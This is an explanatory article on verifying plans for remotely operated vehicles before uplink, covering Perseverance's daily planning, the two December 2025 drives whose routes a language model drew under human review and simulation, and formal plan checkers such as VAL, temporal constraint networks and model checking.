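# Checking AI-generated plans for remotely operated vehicles before they are carried out

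## Why does a plan have to be checked before it is sent?

Operators can steer many remotely operated vehicles live, with a camera picture and a joystick. Other vehicles are too far away or out of contact for too long, so their operators write a plan in advance, a set of instructions that the vehicle carries out on its own before reporting what happened. Mars rovers are the clearest case, and the team behind NASA's Perseverance rover has described its daily routine in detail. Software now writes a share of these plans. In December 2025, a language model (an AI system trained to produce text or code) chose the route for two of Perseverance's drives. Whether a person or software writes a plan, the people responsible for it have to find its mistakes before uplink, when they send it to the vehicle, because a later correction may arrive too late or not at all.

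### Signal delay and contact

The distance between Earth and Mars ranges from 54.6 million to 400.2 million kilometres. A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to cross the shortest distance and 22.4 minutes to cross the longest, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. To steer a rover from its camera pictures, an operator needs a signal to travel each way. Controllers call this round trip the two-way light time (ESA, *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*), and for Mars it is between 6 and 45 minutes. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) gives the Perseverance rover's wheel speed as just over 4.2 centimetres a second. If an operator saw a dangerous rock in a picture and sent a stop command at once, a rover moving at full speed would travel about 15 to 110 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command.

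That would still allow a slow conversation, but contact is the tighter limit. Mars's rotation leaves the rovers without a line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day, and their own radios are slow over such a distance, so they send most of their data through orbiters passing overhead. Four orbiters now do this work. Mars Express is a backup, Odyssey carries rover data on at most one pass a day, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter on one to three, and the European Trace Gas Orbiter on two to four. NASA lost contact with a fifth, MAVEN, on 6 December 2025 and gave up on it the following June. Contact is also disrupted during solar conjunction, when the Sun is between the two planets, most recently from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Scientific American. Verma and colleagues write that the team typically has at most one opportunity to send commands each sol (a Martian day,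 about 24 hours and 40 minutes), and one set of commands sometimes has to last for several sols.

### One planning day

Missions plan in cycles of different lengths. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) describes a longer "strategic" cycle and a shorter "tactical" one, and notes that the names vary between missions. Curiosity, the older of the two working rovers, has a "supratactical" cycle in between, which *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes as a bridge between the scientists and the engineers who communicate with the rover. The tactical cycle ends with an uplink. On Perseverance, the tactical cycle goes roughly as follows.

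Perseverance often collects more data than it can send in one sol, so the team marks one relay pass per sol as "decisional", meaning that its contents should reach Earth before planning starts. After a drive, the pictures of the new surroundings belong on this pass, because the team needs them to pick a rock or draw a path. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes this arrangement and the web-based program of the same name, in which the team builds its activity plans. The program displays a warning when its model predicts that the pictures will not fit on the decisional pass.

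At the kickoff meeting that follows, the team reviews the previous sol's plan and the decisions due that day, according to Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* (the T-DOC, or tactical documentarian, takes the notes). The team already knows most of what the new plan will contain, but not the specific targets. A separate shift keeps a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols, and the tactical team starts from the earliest part of it. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) outlines how scientists then decide which observations they want and engineers run simulations to tell them how many are feasible.

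Specialists for each instrument then edit their own activities in a shared plan file. Meanwhile, rover planners, who plan the drives and arm movements, sketch the drive over a three-dimensional view of the terrain. COCPIT models durations, data volumes and battery charge, and rejects values outside the permitted range. When the edits are complete, a user with the right permissions locks the plan.

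Software turns the sketched plan into command sequences, which are ordered commands in a format the rover can execute. These run to hundreds of lines, sometimes thousands. Rover planners seldom write them by hand and mostly use macros, which are templates that expand a few inputs into a block of commands. According to Verma and colleagues, macros reduce the opportunities for operator error. The team checks the sequences against the flight rules, the written operating constraints that it may not break without a waiver. It also simulates the rover's movements on a terrain model built from orbital images and the rover's own stereo images. According to slides by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, validating the commands required a high-fidelity version of the flight software that could run on the ground.

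The team reviews the locked plan once more in a reconciliation meeting. According to Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator at the University of Florida who described the note-taker's day, this meeting ends about six hours after planning begins, with work on the uplink still to do. Before landing, the mission had aimed for a five-hour timeline, according to *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019). After the uplink, the rover carries out the sequences alone and sends back the results on a later decisional pass, so a mistake can easily go unnoticed until a day after the last chance to correct it.

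### What the plan contains and what wrote it

One kind of plan is a route, which is a list of waypoints. These are fixed locations that the vehicle must reach before it starts the next instruction. Human planners usually set them no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

An activity schedule sets out what the vehicle does and when. The fields JPL (2025) lists for each activity include its priority, duration, average and maximum power, window of permitted times and any dependence on other activities. For instance, pictures after a drive may start only once the drive has succeeded, and they must finish before the decisional pass. The ground team used to fix the times in advance, but on 5 October 2023 a program on the Perseverance rover called the Onboard Planner began to adjust them (Chien, Francis and Gaines,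 *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that this raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

The vehicle executes the command sequence, but a single drive also appears on the map as a line and in the schedule as a block of time. The drive can be right in one of these places and wrong in another. Its route can be safe, but it can still overrun its scheduled time and drain the battery. Even if the route and schedule are both right, one command can give the wrong heading.

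The likely mistakes also depend on what produced the plan. A search or scheduling program tries placements and keeps those that satisfy its constraints. Copilot, the scheduling program that works with COCPIT, takes in each activity's predicted duration, power draw and dependencies, adds the heating that the hardware needs beforehand, and does not schedule an activity that breaks a restriction. Such a program seldom violates a constraint in its own model, and its errors come from inaccuracies in that model. JPL (2024) describes estimating what an activity will use as difficult, largely because durations and actual temperatures are hard to predict. Deliz and colleagues warn that errors in predicted data volumes compound from one plan to the next unless the team replaces the predictions with real values. The search can also be incomplete. To save computing time, the Onboard Planner does not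 backtrack across placements (JPL, 2025), so an activity placed early can shut out a later one that would have fitted in a different order. This wastes part of a day but does not harm the rover.

Numerical optimisers treat the plan as a set of numbers *x*, such as positions and speeds along a path, and adjust them to make an objective *J(x)* as small as possible while keeping every constraint *g(x)* ≤ 0. The best solution often lies on a constraint, where *g(x)* = 0. The path then reaches the maximum permitted tilt or touches the edge of a boulder, and a small error in the map is enough to break the constraint. Many optimisers also enforce the constraints only at sampled points, so the path can hit an obstacle between two safe points. An optimiser may also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but still poor overall.

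A language model writes a plan as text, piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Nothing in this process checks the plan against its constraints unless engineers add a separate program to do so. Typical errors are inventing a plausible command that does not exist, swapping coordinates or units, dropping a condition from the instructions halfway through a long file, and labelling a sand ripple in an image as bedrock. Such a mistake may look exactly like the correct lines around it, whereas a scheduling program that fails often leaves a visible gap or an error message.

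*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of assurance that autonomous behaviour will work as expected as one of the major barriers to wider use of autonomy. Better plan generators make fewer errors, but someone still has to be able to show that a given plan has no serious ones.

### Verification, validation and the layers of checking

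Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a plan or program meets its stated specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the real setting. A plan can pass the first check and fail the second. Perseverance's steering motors had their first faults on sols 896, 897 and 899, after more than 20 kilometres of driving. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, attribute the first two faults to rocks that showed only a small part above the surface, with the rest held fast underground. A plan can respect every limit on the height of visible rocks and still jam a wheel against one of these.

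A daily plan has to be well formed, obey the rules, and work in the real terrain. Checking the first two is called verification, and checking the third is called validation. COCPIT stores plans in an XML format called Rover Markup Language, and software checks the form of each file by comparing it with a schema, a description of the structure that the format permits. Checking the rules requires the flight rules themselves and a prediction of things like battery charge. If a rule is stated precisely enough, a program can return a definite yes or no, although a yes is only as good as the prediction behind it. No file contains enough information to settle whether the plan will work in the real terrain, so before the drive people can only gather evidence that it will.

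There is also little time to check each plan. JPL began verification and validation tests of the Onboard Planner in October 2021 and put the program into use two years later. But each sol's final plan exists for only a few hours before uplink, and the rover normally runs it once. Teams therefore rely on several layers of checking, each covering something different.

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
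| Rules | Whether the commands, their values and their order satisfy the written constraints |
| Geometry | Whether the path stays clear of obstacles, steep slopes and forbidden zones on the map |
| Simulation | What the vehicle would do with these commands under modelled conditions |
| Human review | Whether the plan serves its purpose and allows for hazards missing from the software's data |
| Limits on board | Whether tilt, wheel slip, motor current and similar quantities stay within bounds during execution |

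These layers overlap only partly, and they are not independent. If the geometric check and the simulation use the same terrain map, neither will detect a boulder missing from it. Human review covers some of that gap, because rover planners draw keep-out zones around hazards that the rover's software cannot detect from the shape of the ground. The onboard limits also have gaps. Perseverance can measure wheel slip only through visual odometry, which tracks terrain features between stereo images generally taken a metre apart. The slip limit takes effect only when a new measurement comes in, and it offers no protection on a drive without visual odometry.

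### Missed errors and false alarms

Checking a plan can catch an error that would end the mission, but it can also raise a false alarm that wastes a day. Spirit, an earlier Mars rover, sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually stopped trying to free it. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, counts this among the reasons for today's caution. In Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet*, the rover driver Scott Maxwell compares a wasted sol (a Martian day) to about $4 million, or forty years of pay at $100,000.

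A rough calculation can weigh the cost of a lost day against the risk of losing the vehicle. Let *p* be the probability that a suspect plan would destroy the vehicle, *L* the value of the vehicle and *c* the cost of a lost day. Holding the plan back is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*. With Maxwell's figure of $4 million for a lost day and a rover worth $2 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 500. Even a check that raises a hundred false alarms for every fatal error it catches is therefore worth having. A 1-in-500 risk would still be far too high to accept every day. A rover that ran it on every sol would have about a 3% chance of lasting to sol 1,707, when Perseverance made the first of its two AI-planned drives. The calculation is crude, since the team can often repair a suspect plan the same afternoon without losing the day.

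Slow checks reduce what a rover can do, even when they find no problems. Deliz and colleagues point out that a shorter uplink process lets the team wait for more data before it starts planning, which allows the rover to do more each sol. An extra hour of checking leaves the team an hour less to wait for that data.

Overcautious checks can also stop a vehicle that has a safe way forward. On sol 1096 Perseverance entered terrain where AutoNav, the software that steers it around obstacles between waypoints, repeatedly found no acceptable path with the conservative settings that had worked well until then. Human planners took over for two months. Verma and colleagues report that the planners' 35 drives averaged about 43 metres a sol, compared with about 130 for the mission's AutoNav drives. False alarms don't explain the whole difference, because the ground was harder and the planners drove only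 as far as they could see. But the planners got the rover through, so there was passable ground where the software had found none.

Sometimes a team decides that a false alarm is the greater danger. After Perseverance set the helicopter Ingenuity down on Mars in 2021, the rover had to drive clear so that Ingenuity could start charging within 26 hours. Otherwise the helicopter would not have survived the next night. The drive covered five metres of flat, featureless ground. Verma and colleagues, in their account of the first 210 sols, say that the planners switched off the limits on yaw and on some suspension angles, which might have halted the rover unnecessarily, and added an automatic response to clear certain errors and try again. The planners kept the protections against faults that could endanger the rover itself, such as a failed mechanism. The rover drove off without a fault.

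## What was checked when a language model planned two drives on Mars?

On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), the Perseverance rover drove along routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Before sending the commands to Mars, JPL engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover. Rover planners also reviewed the routes and changed at least one stretch. The rover completed both drives. Almost everything public about the test comes from two short announcements, one from JPL and one from Anthropic. Both organisations took part in the test and had an interest in its success. Their announcements differ on what data the model had, how much people contributed and what the simulation was for.

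### How the model drew the routes

The engineers set up the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for software developers, in which the model can read files and write code. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a single prompt would not have been enough. The model needed context, so the engineers first gathered and gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Anthropic does not specify what this material contained.

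According to JPL, the model used orbital images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models, which map the height of the ground. From these it had to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then plot a continuous path with waypoints. The announcements don't give the resolution of the images. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) mention a HiRISE map that the team sent to the rover in the same month for a different purpose. Its pixels were 50 centimetres across, so a rock 30 centimetres wide would be smaller than one pixel.

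The model built each path from ten-metre segments, while human planners usually place waypoints up to 100 metres apart. If the final routes kept the ten-metre spacing, the first had about 21 segments and the second about 25. The model then criticised its own waypoints and revised them. This can catch a waypoint on top of a visible boulder, but it is unlikely to reveal a hazard that the images do not show, because the model is using the same images.

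The model wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers originally developed for the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. The language is based on XML, which puts each piece of data between labelled tags that can be nested. A drive file might, for example, have one entry per movement, with the destination's coordinates inside it. Those coordinates can be wrong even if the file is correctly formatted. Human planners' commands use the same language, so JPL could run the model's output through its existing software.

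### The simulation

The commands then went through JPL's digital twin, a software replica of the rover. Anthropic describes it as the simulation the mission uses every day to confirm its commands, so the team checked the model's plans with a tool it already used for human plans. Neither announcement mentions an extra check designed for AI.

Both organisations say that the check covered over 500,000 variables. JPL calls them telemetry variables, after the measurements that a vehicle reports about itself, such as temperatures and motor currents. Each variable is one quantity in the simulation, not a separate test, so a single simulated drive could produce values for all of them. The number of simulated drives is not public. It is also unclear whether the engineers varied conditions such as wheel slip between runs, or whether any variable went outside its limits.

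### The corridor between the ripples

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers reviewed the routes and found that only minor changes were needed. Anthropic describes one change, made where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which the model had not been given, showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover planners "elected to split the route more precisely than Claude had at this point". This could mean that they moved the line closer to the middle of the corridor, divided it into shorter segments, or both. Either change would help keep the wheels out of the sand.

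A narrow corridor also leaves little room for errors in the rover's estimated position. If the rover is slightly to one side of where its software places it, a path that clears a ripple by a metre on the map may clear it by less on the ground. In December 2025 the rover could not yet correct its position estimate during normal operations by comparing its own pictures with an orbital map. Maimone and colleagues date the first full run of the software that does this to sol 1762, almost two months after the drives.

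Anthropic's explanation is that the model lacked the relevant images. This is plausible, but it is also the explanation most favourable to Anthropic's product. The obvious test would be to give the model the ground-level images and see whether it changed the route, but neither organisation reports having tried this.

Anthropic describes the simulation before the review. If the work happened in that order, the original line had already passed the simulation when the planners decided to change it. The line may have been safe but tighter than they liked, in which case the simulation did not miss a fatal error. JPL says its engineers processed the drive commands before sending them to Mars, which suggests that they also simulated the edited version, but JPL does not mention the edit.

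### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | JPL | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model work from? | The same imagery and data that human planners rely on | Overhead images, without the ground-level images that showed the ripples clearly |
| What did people contribute to the route? | The AI created it without input from human route planners | Rover planners made minor changes during review |
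| What was the check of 500,000 variables for? | Compatibility with the rover's flight software | The rover's projected positions and hazards along the route |

JPL's claim about the imagery fits poorly with its own description of the test, which names only orbital images and slope data, because human planners also use pictures from the rover's cameras. The claim could make sense for the far end of a 200-metre drive, where human planners may have little more than the orbital data because ground-level pictures become less useful with distance. But it does not fit the ripple corridor, where the planners had ground-level images good enough to change the route. Anthropic's version is more credible on this point because it is more specific and includes a correction to the work of Anthropic's own model.

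If the model had every picture that the planners had and still chose a worse line, the planners' judgement was better. If it did not have the pictures, the edit is weak evidence about the model's judgement and mainly shows the harm done by leaving out data that the mission already had.

JPL's claim that there was no human input and Anthropic's account can both be true if JPL means only the first draft. But the claim appears in the summary under the announcement's headline, where a reader could easily take it to mean that no planner changed the route before uplink, which is false if Anthropic is right. The engineers also influenced the draft by choosing what information to give the model.

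The two descriptions of the simulation refer to different checks. A compatibility check tests whether the flight software will accept the commands and run them properly, but a plan that passes could still send the rover into a boulder. A check of positions and hazards predicts where the rover will go and what hazards it will encounter. One simulation could do both, since a replica that executes the commands can also predict the rover's movements. But if the engineers used it only to check compatibility, finding hazards was left to the rover planners and, during the drive, to the rover's own software.

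Press coverage does not resolve these differences, because it draws on the same two announcements. Buntz combines the compatibility check reported by JPL with the minor changes reported by Anthropic, without noting the conflict. Some headlines give the model more credit than either announcement supports, such as Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* and Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*. The model planned the routes on Earth, and the rover's own software did the driving.

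### What the rover did with the routes

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. Both drives were long but not exceptional for this rover. It had covered 411.7 metres on sol 1540, and by sol 1601 it had beaten the Opportunity rover's one-sol record of 219 metres on 37 sols.

The rover also made some choices itself through AutoNav. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the path options the rover was evaluating as it moved. According to Universe Today, rover planners use this kind of reconstruction to understand why the rover chose a particular path.

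JPL has not said how much of each drive AutoNav steered, but a table of driving modes by Maimone and colleagues gives a rough minimum. It covers all driving up to sol 1710, including both AI-planned drives. In one mode, the rover follows the path sent from Earth and ignores its own analysis of the terrain. The farthest it had driven this way in a sol was 93 metres. In another, it analyses the terrain but stops at an obstacle instead of going around it, and its record was 39 metres. Together, these modes could account for at most 132 metres of either drive. The rover almost certainly covered the rest, at least 78 metres of the first drive and 114 of the second, in the mode where it steers itself around obstacles, though the table leaves about 0.7% of the mission's distance unassigned. The real figures are probably higher, because both records were set more than 400 sols before the AI-planned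 drives.

In this mode the rover also avoids keep-out zones, but the announcements do not mention any for these drives. Any zones that planners drew were a further human contribution to the route's safety, while any that the model drew were more output that needed checking.

For the second drive, JPL published an orbital image with the planned route in magenta and the actual route in orange, but no measurements of the gap between them. Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* says that the rover deviated slightly from the planned routes, but gives no source. AutoNav might have found a marginally easier path, or it might have steered the rover away from a rock the model had missed. Determining which happened would require the hazard maps that the rover built on the way.

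The safe arrivals are therefore evidence about the model, the planners' edits and AutoNav together. Two drives are also a very small sample. If each drive had a probability *p* of failing, the chance that both would succeed is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 78%, so the two successes alone rule out very little. The engineers had much better reasons to expect success, including the simulation and their own review. They would need about 1,500 drives without a loss to show with 95% confidence, from successful drives alone, that the risk of losing the rover on each drive was below 1 in 500, the break-even figure in the rough calculation above.

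### What remains unpublished

As of late October 2026, JPL does not appear to have published a technical paper on the test. The closest is a paper by Maimone and colleagues on robotic operations from sol 1267 to sol 1720, a period that includes both drives. It does not mention Claude or generative AI. Vandi Verma, who praised the technology in JPL's announcement, co-wrote it. The team may be saving the subject for a separate paper, or may have considered two drives too small a part of the period to include.

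The announcements do not give the number of attempts, the total number of edits the planners made or the version of Claude they used. The most useful missing information is probably the drafts that the engineers rejected. Two usable routes from two attempts would be impressive, but if there were forty attempts, people were doing much of the selection. Nobody outside the project can repeat the test without the version and the instructions.

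There is also no published comparison with human routes. The AI's routes were described as needing "only minor changes", but planners may make just as many changes to each other's work. A fair comparison would give reviewers unlabeled human and AI routes over the same terrain and count the changes they asked for in each.

Such a comparison would also have to allow for human mistakes. Between sols 1283 and 1305, Perseverance climbed a hill called Summerland Trail on its way up the crater rim. Maimone and colleagues write that the team had expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and the ground looked harmless. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives stopped with faults. The planners eventually got the rover up by heading for the northern side, where rocks were exposed. A language model working from the same pictures could easily have made the same mistake,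 so a similar problem on an AI-planned drive would not by itself show that the model was worse than a person.

Anthropic reports that the engineers expect planning with the model to halve route-planning time and make drives more consistent, but it gives no measurements of either. Drawing the route is only part of a planning day of about six hours. If it took two hours, halving it would save one hour, minus any extra time spent reviewing the model's work. The engineers also had to prepare material for the model, although they could presumably reuse much of it for later drives.

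Even an hour would be valuable to such a short-staffed team. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members left the robotic operations team during the period they cover, and that the mission could replace only 40% of the lost staff because of budget cuts. But a smaller team also has fewer experienced planners to review a model's plans, and the public evidence suggests that rover planners were the ones who improved the line through the ripples.

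### Since December 2025

Neither JPL nor Anthropic appears to have announced another AI-planned drive. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest total distance driven on another world. By then it had driven 45.22 kilometres, and the two AI-planned drives made up about 1% of that. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still describes AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

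Verma (2026) writes in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team is exploring generative AI as a way to propose how to steer AutoNav. That wording suggests that the method was still experimental ten months after the test.

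## How can software check a plan against written rules?

Software can find some mistakes in a plan without simulating the vehicle in detail. If a rule sets a minimum battery charge, a program can subtract the energy that each activity uses and find the point where the charge falls too low. The program needs the plan, the rules and a description of what each activity does, all in a form it can process. Planning researchers share a language for such descriptions, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. The best-known checker for PDDL plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it to judge several thousand plans that competing programs had produced for an international planning competition (*VAL*, 2004). They later extended it for a project on space operations.

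### Stepping through a plan

A PDDL description lists the available actions, the objects involved, the initial state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which change the state. For example, the action "drive from A to B" could require the rover to be at A and its wheel motors to be warm. Its effects would delete the fact "the rover is at A" and add "the rover is at B".

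VAL begins with the initial state, which consists of the facts that are true and the values of quantities such as battery charge. It tests the preconditions of the first action against this state, and if one of them is false, the plan fails there. Otherwise VAL applies the effects to get the next state:

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = (*S*ᵢ − *D*) ∪ *A*

Here *D* is the set of facts the action makes false, and *A* is the set it makes true. VAL also updates the quantities, so a drive that uses 300 watt-hours (Wh) lowers the charge by 300. It tests any constraint that applies at that moment and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) uses VAL in this way to check plans written by language models, though the test would be the same for a plan written by a person.

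Real activities take time and overlap. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended the language so that an action can have a duration, with conditions that apply at its start, at its end or throughout (invariants). VAL splits each action into a start event and an end event and puts all the events in time order. While an action is running, VAL tests its invariants between each event and the next. For example, if an arm must stay still during a long photograph, VAL will detect an arm movement that starts halfway through.

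Battery charge also changes between events. If it falls at a steady rate, VAL only has to test it at both ends of the interval, because a straight line cannot dip below both of its ends. A curve can, as in Howey and colleagues' example of an invariant that requires *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 to stay above zero between *t* = 0 and *t* = 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. VAL therefore has to look for the points where the curve crosses zero. Finding these points is difficult in general, so VAL restricts the kinds of equations a model may contain.

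### An energy and timing example

Suppose a rover has 900 Wh in its battery at 11:00. It has to warm its motors, drive, take pictures and then send data during a radio pass that starts at 14:00. Under the rules, the charge may not fall below 400 Wh, and imaging must end by the time the pass starts. The table shows the plan as written, and the same plan if the drive takes 20% longer and uses 20% more energy.

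| Activity | Planned time | Energy used | Charge left | Time with slow drive | Energy used | Charge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preheating | 11:00–12:00 | 120 Wh | 780 Wh | 11:00–12:00 | 120 Wh | 780 Wh |
| Drive | 12:00–13:30 | 300 Wh | 480 Wh | 12:00–13:48 | 360 Wh | 420 Wh |
| Imaging | 13:30–14:00 | 50 Wh | 430 Wh | 13:48–14:18 | 50 Wh | 370 Wh |
| Radio pass | from 14:00 | 20 Wh | 410 Wh | from 14:00 | 20 Wh | 350 Wh |

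The plan as written follows both rules. With the slow drive it breaks both, because the rover is still taking pictures when the pass starts and the charge ends at 350 Wh.

The plan passed the original check with no spare time and only 10 Wh of spare energy, so an overrun of just over 3% in the drive's energy would have broken the battery rule. The pass result didn't show this. To find out how fragile a plan is, the team has to check it again with worse assumptions, or build a margin into the rule. With a planning limit of 450 Wh, this plan would have failed the original check.

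Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, found a similar sensitivity in a plan for Beagle 2, a small Mars lander. The plan began shortly after dawn and required the lander to photograph a rock and then examine it with a microscope. VAL accepted the finished plan but rejected it when the researchers set the starting battery charge close to the minimum, because early in the day the instruments drew more power than the solar panels produced.

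The plan had also needed several rounds of repair. The first draft did not focus the microscope or move it to the rock. VAL's repair tool added both steps, but after a further correction the arm was scheduled to move during a close-up photograph that required it to stay still. The tool then moved the photograph 99 seconds earlier and the arm movement 66 seconds later. Howey and colleagues made the tool stop after each round so that a person could reject a repair. The example shows why a plan should be fully rechecked after any edit, including a human planner's late improvement to a route. Beagle 2 was lost on arrival in December 2003, so nobody could compare VAL's results with a real day of operations.

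### Why checking is easier than planning

Checking a plan is easier than finding one, because a checker follows only the sequence of actions it receives, while a planner has to find a good sequence among many possible ones. The PDDL model of Beagle 2 began with over 50 actions. Choosing from 50 actions at each of seven steps gives about 780 billion possible sequences, but a checker only has to go through the seven actions in one of them. Planning programs can skip most of the bad sequences, but in the worst case their search still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

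*Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) describes a program that works out what a team has agreed by generating candidate plans and running the plan validator VAL on them. This is practical only because each check takes little computing time. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), Abdulaziz and Koller timed their own validator on plans for competition problems. It was consistently slower than VAL but never took more than a second.

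They also argue that a checker should be simple enough for people to inspect, so that they can trust a plan it approves even if a much more complicated program produced the plan. This is useful for language models because nobody can read through a model's internal calculations and confirm that they respect a battery limit. A checker needs only the finished plan to test whether it stays within that limit.

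Checking can be difficult, however. If power changes continuously in the model, VAL may have to solve differential equations. PDDL+, a later version of the language, adds events outside the planner's control, such as a sink overflowing when the water reaches the top. VAL supports PDDL+, according to its home page, titled *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*. But when Fox and Long described PDDL+ in 2003, they still considered it an open question how difficult such plans were to check.

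### Timing limits as a network

Software that only needs to check whether a set of time limits is consistent can use a faster method, based on the networks that Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) introduced in *Temporal constraint networks*. Each event is a node, and each limit is an arrow with a numerical weight. An arrow from event *i* to event *j* with weight *w* means that *j* happens at most *w* minutes after *i*, or *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *w*. A minimum gap becomes an arrow in the opposite direction with a negative weight. For example, if a drive takes at least 90 minutes, its start time minus its end time is at most −90, so the arrow runs from the end to the start with weight −90.

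The timing limits in the rover example form a loop:

| Limit | Arrow | Weight in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The pass starts no later than 14:00 | 11:00 → pass starts | 180 |
| Imaging ends by the time the pass starts | Pass starts → imaging ends | 0 |
| Imaging ends at least 30 minutes after the drive | Imaging ends → drive ends | −30 |
| The drive takes at least 90 minutes | Drive ends → drive starts | −90 |
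| The drive starts at least 60 minutes after 11:00 | Drive starts → 11:00 | −60 |

The weights add up to 0, so the limits can be met with no time to spare. If the drive takes 108 minutes, the total is −18 and the limits can't all be met. When the five inequalities are added, each event's time appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the times cancel and leave 0 ≤ −18, which is false.

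A loop with a negative total (a negative cycle) therefore proves that no start times can satisfy all the limits. Without a negative cycle, at least one schedule works, and the shortest paths through the network provide one. Standard algorithms can check for negative cycles and find a schedule in a time that grows at most with the cube of the number of events. If there is a negative cycle, the team can use it to see which limits conflict. Here the team has to free up 18 minutes, perhaps by cutting imaging from 30 minutes to 12.

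The fast method requires each limit to set a single range. *Temporal Constraint Satisfaction Problem (TCSP)* describes networks of such limits as tractable, meaning that a computer can solve them without explosive growth in computation. A rule such as "before noon or after 14:00" allows two ranges, and twenty such rules give more than a million combinations.

Checking for consistency is not enough when durations are uncertain. If the team entered the drive as lasting between 90 and 108 minutes, the network would still be consistent, because a 90-minute drive satisfies every limit. But how long the drive takes depends on the terrain, so the team cannot count on 90 minutes. It needs to test for controllability, a stricter condition that requires the rover to be able to meet the limits for every duration in the range.

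### Plans with branches

A plan can also contain instructions that depend on what happens. In PLEXIL, a NASA language for such plans, a step can start, repeat or be skipped according to conditions the vehicle tests while carrying out the plan. Checking one sequence of steps is not enough, because a different sequence may break a rule. A model checker is a program that explores every state a modelled system can reach and tests a rule in each one. If it finds a violation, it returns the path that led to it, called a counterexample.

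In the rover example, the team might add an instruction to skip imaging if the drive ends after 13:30. The slow drive would then leave 420 Wh, and the radio pass would reduce the charge to exactly 400 Wh, which the rule allows. A drive that goes as planned would still end the day at 410 Wh. The team could check both cases and approve the plan.

But a drive can finish on time and still use 360 Wh. The rover would then start imaging and end at 350 Wh. If the model lets duration and energy vary separately, a model checker tries all four combinations and returns this one as a counterexample. The team can fix the plan by allowing imaging only if the rover also has at least 470 Wh after the drive, which is enough for imaging and the pass. The result still covers only the values in the model, so it does not rule out a drive that uses 400 Wh and breaks the battery rule before the rover reaches the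 branch.

Each independent two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so ten branches give 1,024 paths and thirty give more than a billion. Model checkers reduce the work by merging paths that arrive at the same state, but checking a large model can still take more time or memory than is available.

Rules for a model checker are often written in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time. Translating an engineer's sentence into it correctly is a separate problem. Researchers have also translated whole PDDL plans into temporal logic to check them. Abdulaziz and Koller object that people then have to trust both the translation program and the model checker, which are larger and harder to inspect than a simple validator.

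Perseverance's Onboard Planner, which adjusts activity times on the rover, raises the same problem of many possible outcomes. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, say that the original idea was to "simulate the multiverse" before approving a plan, but the team settled on simulating the most likely case and dealing with the problems it revealed. The team also does not allow a sol (a Martian day) to branch into different main activities, so a day planned for driving cannot become a day of drilling. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that these and other limits usually leave little doubt about how the day will go. Simulating only the most likely case is a reasonable way to save time, but it does not prove that every possible schedule is safe.

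### Flight rules in practice

Flight rules usually start as sentences in a document, and engineers have to turn each one into something a program can test. This is easy for some rules. For example, the Perseverance team does not use the instruments on the rover's mast while the arm is placing an instrument, and a program can test this by checking whether the two activities overlap in time. A program cannot test a rule such as "avoid loose ground" until somebody defines loose ground and supplies data about it.

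JPL has long used SEQGEN for this work. It expands a command sequence into individual commands, predicts when each will run and tracks the spacecraft's modelled state. It flags any command that would break a coded rule. SEQGEN works much like VAL, but on a spacecraft's own commands. Hazelrig and colleagues list it among the programs used to plan for Perseverance.

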